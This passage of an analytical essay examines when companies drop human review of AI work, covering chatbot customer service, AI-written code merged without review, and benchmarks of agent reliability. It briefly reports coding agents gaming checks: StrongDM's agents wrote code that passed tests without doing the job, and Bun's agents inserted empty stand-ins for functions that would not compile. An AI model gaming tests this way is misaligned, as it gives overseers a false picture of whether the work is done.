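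McDonald's tested AI before removing any staff. It bought a speech recognition company in 2019 and tried automated ordering at ten Chicago restaurants, where it reported 85% accuracy and said staff had to step in on about 20% of orders. It partnered with IBM in October 2021, and the trial ran in about 100 restaurants until McDonald's decided to end it in 2024, according to *McDonald's is ending its AI drive-thru test with IBM* in Nation's Restaurant News.

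McDonald's never said how accurate its AI drive-through assistant needed to be. Customer Experience Dive notes that the company did not explain how it had judged the system, and that analyst reports in 2022 had suggested the technology was performing below expectations. The system reportedly struggled with accents and dialects, and customers posted videos of wrong orders (Silicon UK's *McDonald’s Ends Its AI Drive-Through Assistant Experiment*).

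For comparison, Popeyes in Britain reported 97% accuracy in its own pilot, according to ABC News' *McDonald's is ending its test run of AI-powered drive-thrus with IBM*. The two companies may have measured accuracy differently. For example, if errors are independent, a system that gets 97% of items right gets 86% of five-item orders entirely right.

A wrong order costs little and is easy to notice, so a restaurant can tolerate a fairly high error rate before checking every order is worth the cost. But if staff have to step in on 20% of orders, a restaurant taking 60 orders an hour needs someone to step in 12 times an hour, each time immediately because a driver is waiting. That worker can't go far from the headset, so the restaurant saves little. A call centre can spread its escalations over many agents, which makes the same 20% much easier to handle.

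### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles* reports that the bank claimed the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week.

Even if that figure was right, it was weak support for the cuts. Each of the 45 people would have handled only about nine of the 2,000 weekly calls a day. If a call takes ten minutes including notes, one person working 35 hours a week can handle 210 calls, so the bot would have replaced about ten people. The bank may have had other reasons for choosing 45.

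Staff said calls were in fact rising. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* says that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones, and that the bank refused to disclose its call volumes. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. By 21 August the bank had conceded that workloads had increased and the jobs were not redundant, according to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025). The bank apologized and let the staff keep their jobs, move to other roles or leave with a payout.

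These people stayed to do their ordinary work as well as to take escalations. The bank had misjudged how much work remained, a mistake it could have made even if the bot had answered every question correctly.

### Klarna's return to hiring

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, launched its AI assistant in early 2024. After a month it announced that the assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of its customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. According to the announcement, reprinted as FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats in its first*, customer satisfaction was on par with that for human agents, and repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%. Klarna measured all of this itself. It described the assistant as more accurate than people but reported only the fall in repeat inquiries, not an error rate.

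In May 2025 Klarna said it was hiring human agents again after service quality declined, according to Quartz's *Klarna credits AI for revenue boost as its growth surges*. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had focused too much on cost. IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire* reports that Klarna's AI assistant did well on routine questions but struggled with those that needed judgment or empathy.

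The new agents work alongside the AI and mostly handle what it can't. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* describes people who log in when demand rises, some of them recruited from Klarna's customers, and a plan to offer human help as a VIP service. Klarna's total workforce has continued to shrink, from around 7,000 employees in 2022 to about 3,000 in February 2026. Siemiatkowski expects fewer than 2,000 by 2030 (Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*).

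In November 2025 he said that the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 agents and had saved $60 million, according to Observer's *Klarna's First Public Earnings Report* (2025). The rise from 700 to 850 is an increase of 21%, while the value of purchases through Klarna grew by 23% in the last year alone. If customer questions grew as fast as purchases, the assistant's share of the work may not have risen, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that the AI had improved.

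Klarna (2026) reports that customer service and operations cost $54 million in the third quarter of 2026, up from $53 million a year earlier. Per $1,000 of purchases, these costs fell from $1.62 to $1.50. But Klarna also reported that the same costs rose by 14% in the second quarter, from $51 million to $58 million. These figures cover more than customer service, so they can't show what the new agents cost, but they suggest that the large savings from AI came earlier.

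### Salesforce's two resolution rates

Salesforce sells a service agent called Agentforce and uses it for its own customers, so the results it reports also promote the product. In 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said that AI had let the company cut its support staff by almost half. ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support* reports that by then the AI and the human staff had each handled about 1.5 million conversations.

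Salesforce reported a resolution rate of around 85% when Agentforce had handled just over a million conversations. At 2.6 million, the company reported a rate of 63% and satisfaction scores that matched those of human agents. If both rates are cumulative and use the same definition, the agent resolved only about 49% of conversations after the first million. A drop that steep seems unlikely. Salesforce may have changed how it counted, or sent the agent harder questions.

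At 45,000 conversations a week, a resolution rate of 85% leaves 6,750 unresolved and a rate of 63% leaves 16,650. A manager who staffed for the first rate and got the second would have more than twice as many unresolved conversations as expected.

The news site SightsIn Plus reports that senior leaders at Salesforce lost some confidence in language models because the agents drifted off task and failed to follow complex instructions. The company reportedly responded by moving towards "deterministic" steps, meaning fixed rules, rather than bringing back support staff. For example, a rule might require an order number before any refund and leave the model only to write the message. Fixed rules make the agent more consistent, but they can also be consistently wrong, as Robodebt's were.

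### Who pays for a wrong answer

A small-claims case against Air Canada showed that a company can be liable for what its chatbot tells a customer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said that customers could apply up to 90 days after the ticket was issued, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to a page that said they could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought full-price tickets to Toronto and back and applied for the reduced fare within a week, but the airline refused.

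In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from a chatbot. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. *A Word of Caution*, by the Canadian law firm McMillan, notes that the decision doesn't make clear whether the chatbot used AI, but the tribunal's reasoning would apply either way.

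By a simple measure, this chat was a success, because Moffatt got an answer and bought a ticket without a person joining the chat. No employee admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading until February 2023, after Moffatt had sent a screenshot. The ruling came a year later.

Few customers would pursue C$650 for 15 months, and this strongly affects what a company gains from using AI. Klarna expected its assistant to add about $40 million a year to profit, or roughly $1.45 per chat at its first month's volume. Suppose an airline saves C$2 per chat, and its staff would have avoided 80% of the chatbot's wrong answers. If every wrong answer cost the airline C$812, the chatbot would save money only if its error rate were below about 0.3%. If only one misled customer in 100 made a successful claim, the average cost of a wrong answer would fall to about C$8, and the chatbot would save money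 at any error rate below about 31%. The true limit would be lower because some misled customers take their business elsewhere, but the airline would find it hard to trace that loss to a chat.

### Surveys of reversed cuts

Several surveys suggest that reversals are common, though some come from firms that profit from hiring or layoffs. The staffing firm Robert Half surveyed 2,000 American hiring managers. According to IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire*, 32% said their organization had removed a role or an employee mainly because of AI or automation and later rehired for the same role. Among those who had rehired, 40% cited human knowledge that AI could not replace, and 38% said the technology needed more human oversight than expected. The 32% figure does not reflect how many people each organization rehired.

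Careerminds' *AI-led layoffs* (2026) surveyed 600 HR professionals who had made layoffs in the previous year. About 36% said they had rehired for more than half of the roles they cut, and only 21% said AI had fully replaced the roles without operational problems. Careerminds sells services for laid-off workers and software for planning cuts. A heading in the report claims that 75% of organizations found the cuts cost more than they saved, but the report's figures show that 31% lost money and 42% broke even.

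Neither survey was limited to customer service, but Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, asked 321 customer service leaders in autumn 2025 and found that only 20% had reduced their staff because of AI. Most had kept the same number of people while serving more customers. Gartner predicts that half of the companies that blamed AI for staff cuts will rehire by 2027 under different job titles, which would make the prediction hard to check. HRD's *When AI redundancies backfire* reports a similar forecast from Forrester, another research company. These forecasts don't show how many companies have already rehired.

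### Cuts before evidence

Klarna and Commonwealth Bank seem to have reduced staffing before they had measured whether their systems were reliable enough. Klarna froze most hiring outside engineering in 2023, before it launched its assistant. Commonwealth Bank later admitted that workloads were increasing when it announced its cuts. Salesforce had data from many conversations, but its 85% resolution rate is weak evidence of how many answers were wrong. McDonald's, by contrast, kept its crews in place until it had enough evidence to end its AI trial.

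Cutting staff early can still make financial sense for a company that can reverse the decision cheaply. Klarna loses about 20% of its employees a year without dismissing anyone. At that rate, a team of 1,000 shrinks to 640 in two years if the company doesn't replace those who leave, and it can resume hiring whenever service gets worse. In a later release on its survey, Gartner reports that 63% of service leaders were reducing staff gradually in this way, while 31% had made or planned layoffs. Customers bear much of the harm because they get the bad service before the company notices it.

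The removal of human review has lasted best where AI answers routine questions and people handle the rest. Klarna still relies on its AI assistant after hiring people for complicated cases, and Salesforce's smaller support staff continued to handle conversations alongside Agentforce. Ingka, which runs most IKEA stores, has a chatbot that can handle about 47% of enquiries. Instead of cutting some 8,500 jobs when the chatbot took over routine questions, the company retrained many of the employees as interior design advisers.

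## Software code merged without human review

Some software teams now let AI both write code and check it. Software companies have better ways to catch errors than chatbot customers, who may never find out that an answer was wrong. The companies can run new code thousands of times before anyone uses it and withdraw it if it fails.

### From a change to a release

A programmer usually writes a change on a separate copy of the code and submits it as a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the shared version. Automatic tests run, a colleague reads the change, and someone merges it. The company may release the change later and in stages, starting with perhaps 1% of users. If errors rise, the company rolls back to the previous version.

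| Step | What a person does | What can replace the person |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Types the code | An AI agent that works from a description |
| Testing | Writes tests and reads the results | Automatic tests, some of them AI-written |
| Review | Reads the change, then approves or rejects it | An AI reviewer, or nothing |
| Merging | Adds the change to the shared code | A rule that merges whatever passes the checks |
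| Staged release | Watches for trouble among the first users | Software that compares error rates |
| Rollback | Decides to restore the old version | An automatic trigger when errors pass a limit |

If AI writes the code, review before merging (prior review) may be the only time a person reads it. An engineer who watches a staged release is doing retrospective review, but sees only the code's effects.

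### The error budget

Teams that run large online services often decide in advance how much failure they will accept. The practice comes from site reliability engineering, which began at Google. A team sets a target for how often its service must work, and the gap between the target and 100% is its error budget. The team can keep releasing changes while some of the budget remains. When it runs out, the team stops releasing new features and works on reliability until the service meets its target again.

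A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so an uptime target of 99.9% allows 43.2 minutes of downtime. If each bad release takes the whole service down for 12 minutes before the team rolls it back, the team can have three bad releases a month and still meet the target, but not four. If it releases 1,000 changes a month, it can tolerate a failure rate of 0.3%.

Now suppose the team releases each change to 5% of users first and catches every failure at that stage. A 12-minute failure then affects only those users and uses 0.6 minutes of the budget. The team can have 72 bad releases, or 7.2% of its changes, without exceeding the budget. Staged release divides the loss from each error by 20, so it multiplies the removal threshold by 20. This gives software teams a strong reason to drop human review while their error rate is still fairly high.

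The budget covers only the failures that a team measures. A flaw that lets a thief copy customer records without interrupting the service uses up none of the allowed downtime.

### Written by AI, or unread by people

In February 2026 Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, told investors that agents write about 50% of the company's code, according to The Stack. Such figures don't show how much of the code a person has read.

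*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured both at a mid-sized software company, whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and used colleagues whose AI use had not changed to account for company-wide trends. Comparing users with non-users would have exaggerated AI's effect, because early adopters had already been much more productive than their colleagues.

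| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with the company's "created by AI" label | near 0% | about 90% |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share that developers merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer roughly doubled, but part of the rise came from company-wide trends. The main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46, but the exact size is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use it. Pull requests also grew longer, so developers had not met the target by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

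By April 2026, AI wrote about 90% of pull requests, and about 32% of all pull requests had no human review. The total had roughly tripled, so for every 100 pull requests before, there were now 310. About 99 of the 310 had no human review, nine times as many as the 11 or so before. People were also reviewing more pull requests, and about 65 of the 310 had a written comment from a human reviewer, compared with 39 of the original 100. But the number of reviewers had grown by only half, and most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment. Some of these may have been nominal review, but a programmer can also read a change carefully and have nothing to add.

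The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The decline is also consistent with AI reviewers catching the errors people used to catch, or with people never having caught many of them. However, someone has to notice a fault before reverting the change that caused it. The researchers also estimate that bug fixes per developer grew by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests, but they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code.

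### Approving what an agent does

Coding agents also run commands on a programmer's computer, and a bad command can delete data before any pull request exists. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user to approve each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that as users gained experience, they more often let it run without asking. Notes on the study by jc-aiwiki put automatic approval at about 20% among new users and over 40% among people with at least 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so some seem to have switched from approving every step to watching and stepping in.

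Anthropic attributes the rise in automatic approval to growing trust, but adds that some users may be changing a setting to suit their preferences. People who dislike working with an agent may also stop using it long before their 750th session, so the most experienced users probably trusted it more from the start.

In August 2026 Anthropic began making an automated check the default in Claude Code for individuals and small teams. A classifier now reviews each action and blocks risky ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request for approval with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 143 of these commands, or 13.6%, while the automated check blocked 937, or 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50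 or more requests.

The automated check missed only six of the commands that the testers caught, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone. A company that already had the check would therefore gain almost nothing by also asking people like these testers to approve every action.

Anthropic sells the product. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. The experiment also covers obviously dangerous commands, not subtle mistakes in code. In real use, people approve 97% of requests, most of which are probably safe. But when the agent presents a whole plan, they reject it 39% of the time, which suggests that people review more carefully when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

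### A team that forbids human review

McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, describes an AI team he co-founded in July 2025 at StrongDM, a company that makes software for controlling access to companies' computer systems. The team adopted rules that people must not write or review code.

The team's agents made little progress until the team added tests. The agents then wrote code that passed the tests without doing the job. For example, a program that accepts every password will pass a test that only checks whether it accepts the right one. An agent that can edit the tests can also change them to match faulty code.

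The team therefore wrote scenarios, which describe what a user does from start to finish, and often stored them outside the code. An AI model judges the results, and the team measures "satisfaction", the share of runs that would probably satisfy the user. To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the team built copies of outside services such as Slack and Google Docs. The copies also let it test failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services. StrongDM says people still decide what the software should do and which scenarios it must handle.

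If 3,000 independent runs all succeeded, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.1%. But that estimate would apply only to situations that someone had thought to include, and the AI judge might overlook the same errors as the AI that wrote the code. McCarthy gives no satisfaction score or count of failures in service, so his account doesn't show how well the method works.

StrongDM has replaced the cost of human review with a large bill for computing. McCarthy suggests that a team should spend at least $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer. Over 21 working days, that is about 25 times the $856 per developer that the company in He's study spent on Claude Code in April 2026.

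Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that this approach upsets the usual way of assigning responsibility for software, and that regulation is not ready for it. The law could hold StrongDM liable whether or not an employee approved the code, as with automated insurance denials. But after a failure, the company might have no one to explain the code to a customer or a court.

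### One engineer and 64 agents

Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs, and its command-line version has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors that had caused crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) explains how he did this in 11 days in May 2026, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had bought Bun the previous December, so he was using his employer's product.

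For each piece of work, one copy of Claude wrote the code and two others looked for errors. The reviewers received only the change, not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. Another copy then made the corrections. Sumner tried this on three files before extending it to all 1,448. When something went wrong, he usually changed the instructions instead of the code. At one stage, for example, the agents put empty stand-ins in place of functions that would not compile, so he changed the reviewers' instructions to stop such workarounds.

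Sumner merged the new version once it had passed all of Bun's existing tests on every platform, with none skipped or deleted. On one version of Linux, the tests made almost 1.4 million checks. He also read a lot of the code. But the change added more than a million lines, and he would have had to read about 150 lines a minute to read them all in 11 ten-hour days.

By July, Bun's team had found and fixed 19 bugs that the port had introduced, while the new version had removed 128 old ones. The work cost about $165,000 at list prices, and Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year to do it. Claude Code has used the new version since June, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed. The programmer Willison (2026) found evidence of the new version in his own copy of Claude Code.

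The port was unusually well suited to this approach. The old program already defined the right behaviour, and because its tests were written in a third language, they worked on the new version without translation. A team that builds a new feature has no old version to compare it with. Even with these advantages, the tests missed some faults. One piece of code ran in the version programmers use for debugging but was missing from the version for users. A temporary value left in the code lowered the limit on stored filenames from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects exceeded the new limit.

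Sumner merged the code when he was confident enough to commit to the rewrite. He did not consider passing the tests enough for a full release, so he offered the code as a preview while the team kept looking for faults.

### Amazon's outages

Amazon has restored some human checks after outages, although it disputes how far AI was to blame. The first outage, in December 2025, affected a tool that customers of its cloud business, AWS, use to track their spending. It lasted 13 hours, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026). An employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let an AI agent resolve a problem on its own. Amazon blamed a person for setting access permissions wrongly, and said any tool could have caused the same fault. It still made review by a colleague mandatory for access to live systems.

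In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week. During one of them, shoppers could not check out for about six hours (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). That is more than eight months of the downtime allowed by a 99.9% availability target. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, cites a Financial Times report that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by less experienced colleagues.

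Amazon denies that it introduced such a rule. It says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code, and that only one involved an AI tool, which gave an engineer wrong advice based on an outdated internal page. The engineer was the human check on the AI but followed the advice.

NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that Amazon then began a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, requiring two reviews before each change. This is consistent with Amazon's denial if the rule covers every change, whether or not AI helped make it. The reset suggests that Amazon values human review most where a failure affects many customers, but it doesn't show that AI caused the failures.

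*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers a report suggesting that four in five organizations have had outages because of AI code. That figure can't show whether AI writes worse code than people do. A company where AI writes 90% of the code should expect that code to cause about 90% of its code-related outages, even if it is just as reliable as human code.

### Errors that tests and rollback miss

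Tests and rollback make software a good candidate for early removal of human review, but they work mainly on faults that appear quickly and do reversible harm. Security flaws often take longer to appear, and the harm they do is often irreversible. Most tests check whether a program does what it should, so they can miss a flaw that also lets someone do what the program shouldn't allow. Rollback can remove the flaw but can't recover stolen data.

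IT Brew's *What to do about troubles with AI-generated code* (2026) cites a finding by Veracode, which sells security testing, that 45% of AI-generated code contains security vulnerabilities. Without a comparable figure for human code, this doesn't show that AI-generated code is worse. Companies can automate part of the search for such flaws. Bun's team put the new code through 11 rounds of AI security review and now continuously feeds its parsers generated inputs. After 100 billion runs, this testing had led to about 15 proposed fixes, which people review.

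Some faults also stay hidden until conditions change. In July 2026 Microsoft released a fix for servers that handle traffic to its office software. Woodruff (2026) reports in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* that the fix contained a bug that made servers lock up under a certain kind of load. The faulty fix was in service worldwide for more than three months before it contributed to a major outage. A staged release lasting a few days would probably have missed the bug. Rolling back a change is also harder after three months, because later changes may depend on it.

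Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with the outage. Roda, in *When nobody checks the work*, notes that nobody has linked it to AI and that existing safeguards failed to detect or contain the problem. Human review therefore does not guarantee that this kind of fault is caught, and a fair comparison would have to count the faults people miss as well as those AI misses.

Poor maintainability is even less visible, because each change may pass its tests while the whole program slowly becomes harder to understand and change. Earlier research cited by He and colleagues is divided. Some studies found that AI-written code brought a trade-off between speed and quality, or that programmers had to rewrite it more often, but a controlled experiment found that later developers had no more trouble with code that AI had helped to write. The study by He and colleagues can't settle this, because it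 ended ten months after the company set its target and reverts don't measure maintainability.

In the same study, output rose by 44% in newer codebases when developers adopted AI, but by only 12% in those from before 2022, an increase too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The newer codebases also used more modern technology, so age may not explain the difference. But if AI helps less with old and complicated code, a company that lets its code become tangled could lose part of the gain in output that persuaded it to stop reviewing code.

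Code review also teaches programmers how their colleagues' code works. If a company stops human review and later wants to resume it, its programmers will first have to learn a program that none of them has read.

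## How reliable AI agents are when measured

A team that wants to stop reading AI-written code needs to know how often its agent fails and whether the failures are predictable. Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems, usually don't provide this information. Most report one accuracy figure from a single run, according to Rabanser and colleagues. Some researchers have also tested agents repeatedly on the same tasks, and others have measured how success rates fall as tasks get longer.

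### Twelve measures

Rabanser's group tested agents based on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It divided reliability into four dimensions and used twelve metrics to measure them.

| Dimension | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
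| Robustness | How much accuracy the agent keeps when its tools fail, when data formats change and when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate (calibration), whether successes get higher confidence than failures (discrimination), and a score that combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how severe the harm is when it does |

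Rabanser's group tested the agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, agents serve simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the group used only the other 26. The group ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, and asked the agents afterwards how confident they were.

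Over 24 months of releases, agents' reliability improved much more slowly than their accuracy, with a moderate overall gain on τ-bench and a barely visible one on GAIA. Agents often failed at tasks they had completed on another run, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but some did much worse when an instruction was reworded. Recent models broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

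Calibration improved noticeably, while discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Discrimination is necessary for escalation because, as with the cheque readers, reviewers can't tell which cases to check if every case has the same confidence score, even a well-calibrated one.

Agents can make fewer errors than before even when the overall score stays flat, because Rabanser's group designed its metrics to be independent of accuracy. The metrics describe how failures are distributed more than how many there are. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half of its tasks and always fails on the rest, while a newer version always succeeds on 90% and always fails on the rest. Both get a perfect score for outcome consistency, although the newer one makes a fifth as many errors. A firm applying the removal threshold would care about this drop in errors first.

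Consistency is also hard to measure precisely with only five runs. An agent with an even chance of success on every task should score 0, but would average 0.2 after five runs, because five results can't split evenly and often split four to one. Rabanser and colleagues also note that they used only two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, that they relied on an AI judge for safety, and that their choice of metrics was partly subjective.

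### The chance that every attempt succeeds

A simpler measure, pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at the same task. If an agent succeeds on 90% of attempts and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. *CHI-Bench* (2026), a set of healthcare administration tasks, uses pass^3 to measure reliability, on the grounds that such work has to succeed on every case.

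*Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on τ-bench. The model succeeded on 61% of single attempts, but it succeeded on all eight attempts for only 25% of tasks. If every attempt at every task had the same 61% chance of success, it would have succeeded all eight times on only about 2% of tasks. GPT-4o therefore succeeded almost every time on some tasks and rarely on others. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) recommends using the gap between the observed and expected rates as a quick test for hidden links between attempts, such as shared task difficulty.

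The 25% figure would be too optimistic for an organization that gives an agent eight different tasks. If the organization draws the tasks at random, the chance that all eight succeed returns to about 2%, because a mixed batch will nearly always contain some of the hard ones.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. It pays skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take. It then runs each agent about six times per task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is where it predicts 80%. Both horizons measure task length in human working time, and the agent itself usually takes much less time.

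An agent may succeed every time on some tasks at its 50% horizon and fail every time on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An organization that could recognize in advance the tasks on which an agent always succeeds could hand those over long before its average success rate looked high enough.

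In METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Both doubled about every seven months. METR could not measure a 95% horizon with confidence, and it says a 99% horizon would need many more tasks, most of them very short. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is not evidence of reliable performance. The 80% horizon only partly answers this objection, since an agent that fails one time in five is still far too unreliable for most unsupervised work.

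### Ord's constant failure rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a way to estimate the horizons that METR can't measure. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. If the failure rate is λ, its chance of completing a task of t minutes is e^(−λt). Setting this equal to a success rate p gives a horizon of ln(1/p)/λ. The 50% horizon is therefore ln(2)/λ, and λ cancels when one horizon is divided by the other:

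p horizon / 50% horizon = ln(1/p) / ln(2)

The length of task an agent can complete with 80% success is 0.223/0.693, or 0.32, of the length it can complete with 50% success. For 99% success the fraction is 0.0101/0.693, or about 1/70, and each additional nine, as in 99.9%, divides the length by about ten. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. This pattern would arise if a task consisted of many steps and failing any one of them ruined the whole task, which would suggest that agents seldom recover from their mistakes.

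Claude 3.7 Sonnet fitted Ord's model fairly well, with horizons of 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Claude Opus 4.5 did not fit it, since The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its horizons on METR's old task suite as 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. The table compares Ord's model with the type of curve METR uses, which these two horizons determine completely.

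| Success rate | Horizon with a constant failure rate | Horizon on METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 93 min | 27 min |
| 90% | 44 min | 7 min |
| 99% | 4 min | 7 seconds |
| 99.9% | 25 seconds | 0.1 seconds |

A lower ratio means that success falls more gradually as tasks get longer. If two agents have the same 50% horizon, the one with the lower ratio does worse on short tasks and better on long ones. With a constant failure rate, Opus 4.5 would fail on 6% of 27-minute tasks and succeed on 10% of 16-hour tasks. On METR's curve, it fails on 20% of the 27-minute tasks and succeeds on 33% of the 16-hour ones. An agent can therefore become capable of some long tasks well before it is reliable on short ones. The bottom rows should not be taken literally, because no one has tested agents on tasks lasting a tenth of a second.

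Ord changed his mind after Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a curve that lets the failure rate change during a task. The rate declined for every model, and declined faster for humans. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted this finding and called 99% horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed 99% of the time, "deeply uncertain". Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but their estimates of the 99% horizon differ by a factor of about 20.

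Even the apparent decline in the failure rate during a task may not be real. If half of an agent's tasks have a half-life of ten hours and the other half have one of 30 minutes, with a constant failure rate in each group, the 50% horizon for the mixture is about 97 minutes and the 80% horizon is about 20 minutes. The ratio is 0.21, although the failure rate never changes within any task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves more generally that when the ratio on METR's type of curve is below 1/4, failure rates within tasks could be falling, constant or rising.

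Zhao cites a finding that the 50% horizon is about 2.3 times shorter when all four runs have to succeed than it is for a single run. It would be four times shorter if all tasks of the same length were equally hard and the failure rate were constant. Zhao's own analysis found no evidence that failure rates fall during a task, and some evidence that they rise for five leading models, though it depends on assumptions that can't be verified with the data. The source of the risk would matter to an organization deciding where to put its reviewers, because people should take the hard tasks if some are harder than others, but a check halfway through would do more good if the risk builds up during a task.

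### Week-long tasks and real research

In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks to its suite, as described in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that week is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 80% horizon would be about 7 to 10 hours at the original ratio of four to six between the two horizons, and under four hours at Opus 4.5's ratio.

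These estimates are rough even at 50%. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR also tried tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful.

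OpenAI has estimated how often agents complete its own research tasks without help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives these success rates:

| Human working time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks writing code to run models for users.

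Fitting a METR-style curve to these points gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October, which means it doubled about every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. The 80% result is fragile, because both values are far below the length of the shortest tasks in the table and the mix of tasks may have changed. But Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart imply.

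### Does unreliability slow delegation?

In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think it does, and that this may help explain why agents have changed the economy only gradually. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's broader view of AI as a "normal technology", whose economic effects lag behind its abilities. They expect reliability to remain a barrier unless developers work on it directly. For high-stakes autonomous work, they want accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach it.

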